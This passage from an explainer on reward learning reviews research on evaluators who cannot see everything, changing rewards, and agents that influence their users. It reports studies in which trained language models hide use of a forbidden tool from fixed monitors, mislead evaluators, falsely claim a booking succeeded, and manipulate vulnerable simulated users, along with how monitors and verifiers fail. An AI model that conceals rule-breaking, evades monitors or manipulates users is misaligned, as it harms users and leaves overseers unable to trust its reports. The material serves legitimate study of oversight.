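The last column of the table shows the proposed repair. It changes how the reward model interprets preferences. In the installation example, an ordinary reward model learns that a concealed failure is worth 7. A reward model that includes the evaluator's belief learns instead that

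0.8x + 0.2y = 7

where x is the value of a success and y the value of a concealed failure. The true values, x = 10 and y = −5, satisfy this equation. But so do x = 5 and y = 15, which would make a concealed failure better than a success. The evaluator would give the same feedback in both cases, so more comparisons of the same kind can't distinguish them.

Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It is the set of changes to the return function that some assignment of rewards to states could produce and that would leave the evaluator's expected return the same for every observation. They prove that feedback determines the return function, up to a constant, only if zero is the only such change.

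The CUDA task has an ambiguity because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Feedback therefore determines only an average of the returns for the two outcomes. A reward model may then give a high value to successes with suppressed errors, so that the agent still learns to hide errors, as in the first case of the table. The second case has the same ambiguity, and the researchers attribute its good result to luck. In the NumPy task, the only outcomes that the evaluator can't tell apart are a silent success and not trying. Every state the agent visits when it doesn't try also appears in sequences that the evaluator can identify, so feedback on those sequences determines the return for not trying. The return for a silent success then follows from the evaluator's average of the two. When there is an ambiguity, the repair can even give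 worse results than standard training. In one of the paper's examples, some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to such worse policies.

Feedback from a second evaluator could resolve the ambiguity in the installation example. Suppose this person has the same values but believes a clean log has a 0.5 probability of being a success, and so values it at 2.5. This adds the equation 0.5x + 0.5y = 2.5, and only x = 10 and y = −5 satisfy both equations. However, the designers would have to know what both evaluators believe. If they thought the second evaluator's probability was 0.6, they would infer that a success is worth 11.5 and a concealed failure −11. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, but the size of the effect depends on the problem.

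Nobody has a list of the probabilities a person gives to every possible course of events, and people probably don't think that way. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs about features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. If the designers knew that an evaluator believed the robot was holding the ball, they could count the positive feedback as approval of grasping rather than of what the robot actually did. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about different observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur, much as the second evaluator's belief did above.

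Designers also don't know which features an evaluator uses. Lang and Forré show that a richer set of features can be used in place of the evaluator's own if a linear formula translates between the two sets in a way that fits the evaluator's beliefs. They suggest that the internal representations of large pretrained models might provide such a set, but this proposal is preliminary and they have not tested it.

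### Language models trained on final outcomes

Several experiments from 2024, which Lang and Forré summarize, found similar behavior in trained agents. In one by Denison and co-workers, a language model altered a file without the simulated evaluator's knowledge so that a checklist appeared complete. Wen and co-workers found that language models trained on human feedback misled people with limited time or expertise into thinking the models' answers and programs were better than they were.

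Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, studied the effect of showing the evaluator more of what happened. They trained three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. In one task, the models searched for information to answer questions, and they also had a forbidden tool that revealed the correct answers. The reward depended only on the result. The models used the tool in fewer than 1% of episodes before training and in more than 99% afterward.

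This isn't surprising, since the reward did nothing to discourage using the tool. It is more revealing that training on outcomes had taught the agents to break the rule but usually not to hide it. They presented the tool's answer as an ordinary search result in only 5% to 15% of episodes.

The researchers then added a monitor, a second language model that read the whole record of the agent's work and wrote a critique. Each accusation had to name a suspicious action, quote evidence for it and explain the connection. A third model, the verifier, checked the accusation, and the agent lost reward if the verifier upheld it. In one version the monitor stayed fixed. In the other it trained alongside the agent, earning reward for valid accusations and losing it for false or missed ones. The agents had already learned to use the forbidden tool before this stage. The results for the 4-billion-parameter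 Qwen3 model were:

| | Used the forbidden tool | Used it and disguised it | Succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.9% | 0.1% | 27.6% |
| Trained on outcomes | 99.9% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| With a fixed monitor | 97.3% | 48.5% | 0.0% |
| With a monitor that also trained | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.8% |

The fixed monitor received the whole record but hardly reduced use of the tool, and the agent disguised that use in about half of all episodes, up from 7%. With Gemma 3, the other 4-billion-parameter model, use fell to 48%, but disguised use rose from 15% to 26%. With the 8-billion-parameter model, use fell to 25% and disguised use to 2%. A fixed monitor may therefore reward concealment if it catches open violations more reliably than disguised ones. With another kind of fixed monitor, which gave only a verdict, use of the tool fell at first and then rose sharply. Li and colleagues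 explain that training reinforces any deceptive answer that gets past the monitor, so such answers soon become common.

When the monitor was trained, all three models stopped using the tool. Training also worked when a weaker 3-billion-parameter model monitored the 8-billion-parameter agent. But a trained monitor wasn't always necessary. In a simulated online shop, the largest agent also almost stopped using forbidden tools under the fixed monitor. It made 80.5% of its purchases successfully without them, compared with 85.9% under the trained monitor.

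The third task was a role-play in which the agent had made a mistake or pursued a goal of its own, and a user asked about it. After training on outcomes, the rate of deception rose from 88% to 93% in one model and fell in the other two, from 81% to 77% and from 69% to 31%. These figures don't support Li and colleagues' statement that such training raised deception to nearly 100% in every task. With the trained monitor, the rate was between 6% and 9%, although these figures have wide margins of error. All the models were small and the researchers had planted the forbidden tools, so the experiments are better evidence about how different evaluators affect training than about how often deployed systems deceive people.

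### The limits of seeing more

Checking everything thoroughly takes a lot of work, so Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few thorough evaluations with many simpler ones. In the installation example, if a thorough check gives a concealed failure its true value of −5, the evaluator has to check more than 75% of attempts before concealment scores worse on average than reporting the failure. Checking 10% is enough only if the evaluator scores each concealed failure it finds below −83. Li and colleagues' method also uses a large penalty. When task rewards lie between 0 and 1, a fully confirmed accusation cancels everything the agent gained.

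Large penalties make it important that the accusations are correct. When Li and colleagues removed the check that the monitor's quotations appeared in the record, the verifier accepted about half of the invalid accusations. When they stopped the verifier from reasoning before deciding, it rejected 87% of the valid ones. In both cases, the agents used the forbidden tool nearly every time, although the monitor still had the full record.

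An evaluator may also see everything and not understand it. Lang and Forré give the example of a long attempt at a mathematical proof, which a person can read in full without being able to tell whether it is correct. Other consequences appear only later, as when a user is pleased with advice and discovers a month afterwards that it was bad. *RLHS* (2025) addresses this delay by having evaluators give feedback with hindsight about the outcome, and reports that this generally reduces misalignment.

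Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that even perfect feedback during training has a limit. In a simplified version of their example, an agent answers questions about the weather, and evaluators check its answers against a wind gauge. While the gauge works, an agent that reports its own beliefs gives the same answers as one that predicts what the evaluators will accept. Both earn full reward, so feedback can't favor the honest one. If the gauge later jams at zero on a windy day, the honest agent reports wind and the other reports none.

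Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about the agent's behavior is certain to produce the honest agent. The theorem doesn't show that the other agent is more likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the agent's internals. A monitor can learn to find a forbidden tool call because the call appears in the record, but the two weather agents leave identical records as long as the gauge works.

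## When the reward function changes over time

Many reward functions are non-stationary, meaning they change over time. An agent that sets prices in a shop earns less from the same price when demand falls, and a robot rewarded based on a sensor's readings may earn less as the sensor wears out. People who rate an agent's work may become stricter as they see more of it. In these cases, the reward changes regardless of what the agent does.

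### Switches, drift and rescaling

A change can be abrupt or gradual. If the goal in the column of cells suddenly moves from the bottom to the top, everything the agent has learned about where to go becomes wrong. If the reward at the bottom instead falls by 0.001 per episode while the reward at the top rises by the same amount, recent experience stays roughly correct. The best move from the middle cell changes only when the top reward becomes larger than the bottom one.

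Some changes to the reward function don't change which policy is best. For example, multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the policies keep the same ranking. Rescaling can still disrupt training, because developers often combine the task's reward with terms that don't grow with it. If the reward becomes ten times larger and the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model stays the same, the penalty has a tenth of its former influence relative to the reward. Larger rewards also produce larger policy-gradient updates unless the algorithm normalizes them. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, so rewards of 0 and 10 give the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1.

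### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a designer adds a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends. With discounting, every return rises by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and c = 3, that is 30 for every policy, so their order stays the same.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the ranking of policies if the agent influences how long an episode lasts. For example, in a task without discounting, reaching the goal might take 5 steps and earn 10, while wandering earns nothing and the episode ends after 20 steps. With 3 added per step, reaching the goal earns 10 + 5 × 3 = 25, and wandering earns 20 × 3 = 60. With 3 subtracted per step, reaching the goal earns −5, so an agent that can end the episode after one step by crashing does better, with −3. The designer could restore the original ranking by continuing to add the constant after the goal until step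 20. With 3 added per step, reaching the goal would then earn 10 + 60 = 70, compared with 60 for wandering.

Even in an endless task, adding a constant to every reward affects how a Q-learning agent explores, as shifting the potential does in potential-based shaping. If the agent's estimates start at zero and γ is 0.9, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers all the true values by 10, so the agent keeps trying new actions. Adding 1 raises them by 10, so the agent tends to stay with the first action it tries. In 2022, Sun and co-workers proposed adding a negative constant to make a value-learning agent explore more, or a positive one to make it more cautious.

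### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

Regret is the reward an agent misses compared with some better policy. It is usually measured against the single policy that would have done best over the whole run, which is too lenient if the reward changes. Suppose the agent starts each of 1,000 episodes in the middle cell of the column, without discounting, and the goal is at the bottom for the first 500 episodes and at the top for the rest. An agent that always goes down earns 500. No fixed policy earns more, so the agent has no regret by this measure.

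Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, use dynamic regret instead, which compares the agent with the best policy for each separate episode:

dynamic regret = Σ (V*ₘ − Vₘ)

V*ₘ is the highest expected return any policy could get in episode m, Vₘ is the expected return of the agent's policy, and the sum runs over all episodes. The agent that always goes down has a dynamic regret of 500.

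How low this can be depends on how much the task changes. The variation budget for rewards measures this:

Δᵣ = Σ Σ max |rₘ₊₁(s, a) − rₘ(s, a)|

The budget for reward changes is the sum, over all steps and episodes, of the largest change in any reward at that step from one episode to the next. If each episode in the column can last five steps, moving the goal uses a budget of 5, because the largest change is 1 at each step. Moving the reward gradually, in 500 increments of 0.002, uses the same budget. The total budget Δ also includes changes in the transition probabilities.

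Mao and colleagues' algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, has a dynamic regret of at most the order of

(S A Δ)^(1/3) × H × T^(2/3)

ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and T the total number of steps. This was the best rate among the methods they compared. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on it by more than a factor of H^(1/3). The result assumes a finite number of states and actions, episodes of fixed length, rewards between 0 and 1, a sufficiently long run, and a variation budget that is known in advance. If the budget isn't known, their second algorithm adds a term of the order of H^(3/4) × T^(3/4).

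If the run is eight times as long and the budget stays the same, the bound rises fourfold, so the average loss per step halves. But if the reward keeps changing at a steady pace, the budget grows in proportion to the length of the run and the average loss doesn't shrink. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) points out that regret then grows linearly with time even for the best algorithm.

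### Small changes that take a lot of computation

An agent that knows exactly what has changed may still need a lot of computation to work out what to do. Changing one reward can affect the best action in almost every other state, just as moving the goal reverses the best move in all three cells of the column.

In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) prove that after a change to a single state and action, updating even a rough estimate of the best achievable return takes, in the worst case, time nearly proportional to S × A × H (states × actions × time steps per episode), which is about the size of the whole problem. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture about how quickly any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. They state the result for changes to rewards as well as transitions, but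 their proof changes only two transition probabilities at a time.

By contrast, updating a solution after adding a new action takes time that grows only polynomially with the number of steps and the required accuracy. A new action can't lower the best achievable return, but changing an existing one can raise or lower it. Papadimitriou and Peng suggest that restarting may be better than updating an old solution. However, their theorem concerns specially constructed problems, and many real changes affect only a small part of a task.

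### Why trained agents fail to adapt

*Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues, 2022) compared how two common algorithms cope with a changing reward. The agent walked around an endless world with green items worth +1 and red items worth −1. Over two million steps, the researchers swapped the two values every 100,000 or one million steps, either abruptly or gradually.

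PPO recovered well when the values changed gradually over a million steps. It did worse with abrupt swaps, especially when they came every 100,000 steps. DQN failed under all four schedules. The researchers traced these failures mainly to the replay buffer, which stores past steps so DQN can learn from them again, and to DQN's exploration, which decreases during training.

Suppose the buffer holds the last million steps and the agent collects green items at a steady rate. 100,000 steps after an abrupt swap, nine in ten of the stored green items still carry a reward of +1, and their average reward is +0.8. The average doesn't fall to zero until 500,000 steps after the swap. If the values swap every 100,000 steps, the buffer always holds about as many +1s as −1s for each color, so green and red items both average about zero. PPO avoids this problem because it learns only from recent rollouts.

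An agent that explores less over time can get stuck on an outdated choice even without a buffer. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and then their rewards swap. An agent with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers its estimate for the first lever to 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. The estimate approaches zero but never falls below the other lever's estimate of zero, so without exploration the agent never tries the lever that now gives the reward.

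When the researchers gave DQN a smaller buffer and restarted its exploration at the time of the swap, it recovered from abrupt swaps after a million steps. But this required knowing when the swap would happen, and a buffer that was too small reduced performance in other tests. Prioritizing surprising experiences rarely helped across changes. The experiment used five runs per setting, and the agent received a clear reward for every item it picked up. It therefore gives little evidence about how PPO would cope if rewards were also sparse.

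A third problem is loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in a neural network's ability to learn, which may have affected the plant-watering agent. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier. In 2023, Dohare and co-workers reported training a network on a long sequence of image tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. In 2024, they reported the same problem in a simulated walking robot trained with PPO while the friction of the floor kept changing. Their remedy is to keep resetting a small fraction of the network's least useful units to random values.

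Abbas and co-workers found in 2023 that agents cycling through several Atari games also lost their ability to learn good policies. Lyle and co-workers argued in 2024 that several mechanisms contribute independently to this loss. They found that combining layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network on a similar scale, with weight decay, which keeps its parameters small, was highly effective. The same year, Juliani and Ash found that several remedies from other settings failed in PPO-style training, and some made the problem worse.

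### Forgetting old data

The simplest way to forget outdated experience is to learn only from the most recent part of it, as a smaller replay buffer does. RestartQ-UCB instead divides the run into equal periods and erases what the agent has learned at the start of each one. It chooses the number of periods as

(S A)^(−1/3) × Δ^(2/3) × H^(−2/3) × T^(1/3)

For a task with four states, two actions, eight steps per episode, a variation budget of 8 and a million steps in total, the agent learns over 50 periods of 2,500 episodes, restarting at the beginning of each period. If the budget were 64, it would restart four times as often. Restarting more often keeps the agent's knowledge current but leaves it less time to use what it has learned.

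After each restart, RestartQ-UCB sets every estimate to the highest return that any task of that length could give, so that the agent tries everything again. This is wasteful when rewards are sparse. In a combination lock with 20 positions and a single reward of 1, RestartQ-UCB sets the estimates for the first choice to 20. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial restart, which raises each learned estimate only by as much as the variation budget allows. If the final reward could have risen by at most 0.5 and nothing else could have changed, an estimate of 1 rises to 1.5 and an estimate of 0 rises to 0.5.

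They also replace the fixed schedule with a rule for when to restart. The agent keeps track of the total reward it earned in its first learning period (r_L), in its best period of the same length (r_B) and in the latest one (r_C). With n such periods left, it restarts if

n × r_C < r_L + (n − 1) × r_B

The left side is the reward the agent expects from carrying on with its current policy. The right side is what it expects from restarting, assuming it spends one period learning again and then does as well as it ever has. For example, suppose the agent earns 10 in a period spent learning, 50 in its best period and 20 in a period with its current policy. With ten periods left, carrying on should earn 200 and restarting 460. With only one period left, carrying on should earn 20 and restarting 10, so the agent should carry on even though its policy is outdated.

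Compared with RestartQ-UCB, these changes reduced dynamic regret by 74% in randomly generated tasks and by 91% in a difficult version of the combination lock. The tasks were small simulations. The agent must also know the variation budget for the partial restart and how long the run will last for the restart rule.

### Detecting a change

An agent that can detect changes doesn't need to be given the variation budget. MASTER, an algorithm Wei and Luo introduced in 2021, runs several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm over different lengths of time and restarts if the rewards differ too much from the copies' predictions. In theory, its regret grows at the best possible rate for many kinds of problem. But Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that its detection tests need a run of at least 1.24 billion steps to work. In a run of a million steps, one of the tests triggers only if the average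 reward exceeds an earlier estimate by at least 15, which can't happen when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Without working tests, MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random. Its guarantee is also uninformative for runs of up to about 400 trillion steps, because its upper limit on regret is higher than the total reward the agent could miss. In simulations of tasks with a single state, methods based on quickest change detection did consistently better than MASTER. These methods aim to notice a change as soon as possible without too many false alarms.

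In 2026, de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, combined change detection with renewed exploration in a Q-learning algorithm called MORPHIN. It adds up how far each episode's reward departs from the running average and reports a change when the total passes a threshold. The agent then explores as much as it did at the start of training but keeps its old estimates. The learning rate also rises after a surprise, according to

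η = η_min + (η_max − η_min) / (1 + e^−(|error| − k))

The error is the bracketed term in the Q-learning update. With k = 5, as in the experiments, an error of 5 puts the learning rate halfway between its minimum and maximum, and an error of 10 puts it more than 99% of the way to the maximum.

The researchers tested MORPHIN on a grid of 81 cells with a goal worth 100. Every 300 episodes, the goal moved to the opposite corner. The table gives the average number of episodes until each agent adapted, over 1,000 runs:

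| | First change | Second change | Third change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 256 | not within 300 | not within 300 |
| MORPHIN | 136 | 175 | 168 |

Over the whole run, MORPHIN took about 23,300 steps and ordinary Q-learning took about 40,700. However, the ordinary agent's exploration decreased on a fixed schedule and never restarted. The comparison therefore shows that renewed exploration matters, but not how much the variable learning rate adds. An agent that kept exploring at a steady rate would have been a stronger baseline.

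In a simulated traffic junction, MORPHIN detected an increase in traffic and recovered quickly, although the new signal settings it received at that point may have helped. It did not detect a later drop in traffic to below the original level, because the new rewards were within the range it had already received. Both agents' rewards still improved, but an agent that doesn't detect that its environment has become easier may miss a policy that would now do better.

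### Why sparse rewards delay detection

An agent that rarely succeeds can't learn much from a failure, so it takes longer to notice that its policy has stopped working. Suppose each episode gives a reward of 1 or 0, the chance of success is p, and the reward then disappears. Without any change, n failures in a row have probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 5% significance level, the agent concludes that something has changed once this probability falls below 0.05:

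| Earlier success rate | Failures in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

MORPHIN's test has the same problem. With its threshold of 300 and a goal worth 100, it detects a change after about three failures if the agent used to succeed every time, but only after about 150 if the agent used to succeed in 2% of episodes.

These delays are optimistic because the agent checks after every episode, which gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. If it succeeds half the time and nothing changes, five failures in a row still occur after 62 episodes on average. Waiting for ten failures in a row raises that average to 2,046 episodes but doubles the delay. At a success rate of 2%, the agent would have to wait for hundreds of consecutive failures to make false alarms similarly rare.

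Some changes produce no failures. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) notes that an inferior action can become the best one without any change in the reward from the action the agent normally takes. If one lever's reward rises from 0 to 2, an agent that always pulls another lever for a reward of 1 won't notice. Nonaka and colleagues' restart rule wouldn't trigger either, because the agent's recent rewards haven't fallen.

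The agent can find out only by occasionally trying the other lever, which reduces its reward for as long as nothing has changed. If it tries that lever every 100 episodes, it loses 100 in reward over 10,000 episodes, and once the lever improves, it may miss up to about 100 in reward before its next try. Trying every ten episodes reduces the second loss to about 10 but raises the first to 1,000. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* proves a trade-off of this kind between an agent's regret when nothing changes and its worst-case regret after a single change.

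### Reusing knowledge when the goal changes

When only the reward changes, the agent's knowledge of how its environment works is still correct. Successor features, which Barreto and co-workers introduced in 2017, let it reuse that knowledge. The method describes each step by a list of features, φ, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r = φ · w. For each policy, the agent learns ψ, the discounted total of each feature that it can expect to collect. The value of an action is then

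Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

In the column, the features could be "entered the top cell" and "entered the bottom cell". Starting from cell 1 with γ = 0.9, a policy that always goes up has ψ = (1, 0), and one that always goes down has ψ = (0, 0.81). While the goal is at the bottom, the weights are w = (0, 1), so the two policies are worth 0 and 0.81. If the goal moves to the top, the weights become (1, 0) and the values become 1 and 0. An agent that has learned both policies only needs to learn the new weights before it can switch to going up.

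This works only if the features cover whatever the new reward depends on and at least one stored policy is good at obtaining that reward. The agent also has to observe the new reward to learn the weights, so successor features don't shorten the delay in noticing a change, but they save the agent from relearning the route afterward.

If the reward switches among a few known functions, designers can instead treat the current one as a hidden state and have the agent keep a belief about it. Suppose the agent normally reaches its goal in half of all episodes, the goal has a 1% chance of moving before each episode, and the agent has just succeeded. The probability that the goal has moved is 39% after five failures in a row and 57% after six. A significance test would already indicate a change after five failures because it does not account for how rarely the goal moves.

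Earlier work by Hong and co-workers, cited by Steinparz and colleagues, learns a separate policy for each hidden phase in simpler problems. When an old phase returns, the agent has to recognize it but doesn't have to learn it again. An entirely new reward function would match none of the known phases, so the agent would have to detect that none of its predictions fit. Steinparz and colleagues do something similar by giving PPO a bonus when a model of the environment or the reward makes a wrong prediction. If the model expects +1 for a green item and the agent receives −1, the reward part of the bonus is half the squared error, or 2 before weighting.

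### Cooperation when rewards are rescaled

Rescaling matters more when several agents learn together and use rewards to influence one another. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026) studies this in the Prisoner's Dilemma and related games. In its version, each agent receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 0 and the other receives −3.

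Normalizing the returns removes any common scale or constant, so agents that learn independently behave the same when either changes. But as Altmann and colleagues point out, this doesn't make them cooperate, because each still does better by defecting. In one solution, called MATE, agents reward cooperation by exchanging tokens of a fixed value. In this game, a token has to be worth at least 1 to make cooperation worthwhile. If all the game's rewards become five times larger, that minimum rises to 5, and the original tokens no longer work.

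Altmann and colleagues' method, DRIVE, uses differences between the agents' own rewards instead:

1. An agent whose result was at least as good as it expected sends its reward to its neighbor.
2. The neighbor subtracts this number from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbor subtracts it.

If one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator, the defector reports a reward of 0. The cooperator's reward has averaged −3, so it sends back −3. The defector ends up with −3 and the cooperator with 0, reversing their original rewards. Cooperating now earns a higher reward whatever the other agent does. If all rewards are multiplied by five, the cooperator sends back −15, which has the same effect.

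The researchers trained agents on the Prisoner's Dilemma and on games in which 2, 4 or 12 agents collected coins or apples. They tried four schedules, in which the scale of the rewards rose steadily, rose in steps, decayed toward zero, or oscillated. Over 20 runs per setting, the first three schedules had no significant effect on cooperation under DRIVE. With the oscillating schedule, cooperation dropped briefly whenever the scale came close to zero. MATE did much worse in every case except the apple game with steadily rising rewards, and agents using it sometimes cooperated less than agents with no incentives.

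The largest constant added in any of these schedules was 0.001, so the experiments test rescaling. Only a proof supports the claim that DRIVE also copes with added constants, and it requires the same change to apply to every agent. DRIVE also depends on honest reporting, because an agent that sends back false differences can penalize a neighbor that has done nothing wrong.

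## When the agent's own behaviour changes the reward

A recommender system that keeps showing someone one kind of video may change what that person likes to watch. If its reward comes from the person's clicks, it has also changed its own reward function. An agent can only notice and adapt to changes from outside, such as a moved goal, but when it can cause the change itself, it may get more reward by doing so than by doing its task well.

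### A taste that the agent can move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It adds a parameter θ to the usual states and actions. Here θ describes the person and not, as before, the policy. It covers the person's preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge the agent's actions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the transition probabilities cover the next state and the next θ together:

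T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

An action can therefore change the person's judgment as well as the world.

Suppose an agent recommends videos for ten steps. If it serves the person's present taste, it earns 1 per step, or 10 in all. It can instead spend two steps changing the taste, which earns nothing, and then earn 2 per step for the other eight, or 16 in all. The original taste would value those eight steps at −1 each. Which policy is better depends on whose judgment counts:

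| Who judges each step | Serving the taste | Changing the taste |
|---|---|---|
| The person at that step | 10 | 16 |
| The person at the end | 10 | 16 |
| The person at the start | 10 | −8 |

Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. More data about the person wouldn't remove the ambiguity, because both tastes in the table are already assumed to be known exactly. The numbers also don't determine whether the influence is bad, since they would also fit a music teacher whose pupil sits through two dull lessons and then enjoys music he used to dislike.

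### Whose reward should count

The paper argues that judging each step by the person's taste at that moment often rewards the system for influencing that taste. This objective seems natural because the person with that taste is the one who experiences the step. In the paper's main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob values the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further exposure at +100. From the third step onwards, the system's total reward is higher if it converts him than if it leaves him alone.

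Judging everything by the person's final taste has the advantage of hindsight, but Carroll and colleagues argue that it gives the agent even more freedom to influence people, because it ignores their earlier judgments. The agent would convert Bob even if it had only one step, because Bob would approve of the conversion afterwards.

Using the initial taste avoids both results for Bob, but it can keep people from changing their minds. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist and later has doubts, the best policy under his initial taste is to convert him back. Using the initial taste can also lead the agent to make someone unhappy by changing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so his assistant encourages him. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and values each step of it at −10, but the assistant still earns reward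 under his initial taste for keeping him a poet.

Carroll and colleagues also propose allowing only influence that the person would accept under any taste they could come to have. The agent's policy must score at least as high as doing nothing under every possible reward function. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that can't be improved under one taste without becoming worse under another. In the video example, if doing nothing scores 0 under both tastes, changing the taste fails because it scores −8 under the original one. The weakness of this rule is that it is too cautious. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

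The paper examines four more objectives and finds similar problems. The agent could act on the tastes the person would have developed without it, but this doesn't help Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet. Forbidding any departure from that natural development often leaves the agent unable to do anything. Looking only one step ahead makes the agent less capable and doesn't remove every incentive to influence the person. Designers could choose one reward function as the correct one, but somebody has to decide which one is correct.

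Changing how far ahead the agent plans doesn't solve the problem either. Over H steps, serving the present taste earns H and changing it earns 2(H − 2), so changing it earns more only if H is above 4. A shorter horizon would remove this incentive but could create others. Clickbait, for example, earns a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that ignores the future would favour it. Carroll and colleagues also study problems with two possible reward functions and a permanent change between them. They prove that an agent that maximizes reward, with each step judged by the reward function at that time, will cause the change if its horizon is long enough and the average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it.

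### Which training methods reward influence

The choice of data in existing methods implies which version of a person's taste they use. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually count clicks as they happen, which corresponds to judging each step by the current taste. Standard RLHF asks people to compare finished answers, which is closest to using the final taste, so a language model can get a higher reward by persuading or flattering the evaluator within its answer. Training a reward model once and then optimizing it over long conversations corresponds to using the initial taste. Collecting new preferences from time to time may not undo the lock-in, because a person whom the system has already influenced may ask for more of the same.

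These matches depend on simplifications, and the paper's examples have only a few states. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they do not show how often training leads to these failures.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

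In one of their four settings, the model's behaviour does influence later rewards. A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If the user tries it, the simulation makes the experience pleasant, and the user tends to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the harmful consequences, and far more users went ahead. The researchers call this setup unrealistic. In a therapy setting, by contrast, the users already wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use, so the model exploited an existing preference and didn't have to change it.

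Even when only 2% of users in the therapy experiment were vulnerable and rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and treated the others appropriately. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

Countermeasures had mixed results. In the therapy setting, the harmful behaviour remained even when up to 75% of the training data came from safety datasets. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a setting where a booking tool failed, this stopped the model from claiming that the booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The experiments involved no real users, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. They show that this kind of training can produce manipulation,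 but they don't measure how common it is in deployed products.

Developers have since trained on reactions from real users. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes RLUF, a 2025 method that trains a reward model to predict whether users of a live product will react positively. RLUF improved results in live use but created pressure towards reward hacking, so its developers had to balance positive reactions against helpfulness and safety. The 2026 paper's method instead predicts several kinds of user behavior over different periods. Developers can give a behavior a negative weight if it turns out to indicate reward hacking.

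The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) is more optimistic about user feedback. In a live test of a video recommender, training on user feedback raised watch time by 0.610% and video views by 0.647%, compared with 0.537% and 0.505% for training on a reward model. The report argues that user feedback reduces the risk of reward hacking because it directly reflects what users prefer. This is true of hacks that exploit a reward model's errors. But watch time and views would also rise if the system had changed users' tastes, as in the ten-step example, so these measurements can't rule that out.

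### When the policy outruns its reward model

A reward model can fail even if people's preferences never change. Training moves the policy towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from, and the reward model's scores are least reliable on such answers. Overoptimization occurs when further training raises the reward model's score but no longer improves the answers, or makes them worse.

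Part of the problem is that selecting answers with high scores also selects for overrated ones. Suppose 1,000 answers are equally good, and the reward model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1 point. The model is right on average, but the answer with the highest score is overrated by about 3.2 points. With only ten answers, it would be overrated by about 1.5. Training a policy similarly selects for high scores, so the harder the policy is optimized, the more its answers are overrated. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, accordingly distinguishes whether a reward model fits people's observed preferences well from whether it is safe to optimize.

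Collecting preferences on the new answers and retraining the reward model lowers the score of the overrated answer. But if the new model's errors are just as large and fall on different answers, some other answer will be overrated by 3.2 points. Retraining helps to the extent that it makes the errors smaller overall. If it halves them, the highest-scoring answer is overrated by 1.6 points.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how fixing one exploit led to another. The researchers were training a model to judge answers by writing critiques, and rewarded it for covering the points in human critiques. It learned to write far too many critiques, so they tried a measure that also penalised surplus points. Late in a longer run, the model began repeating identical critiques, and its reward for the critiques rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict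 fell. The researchers then told the program that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

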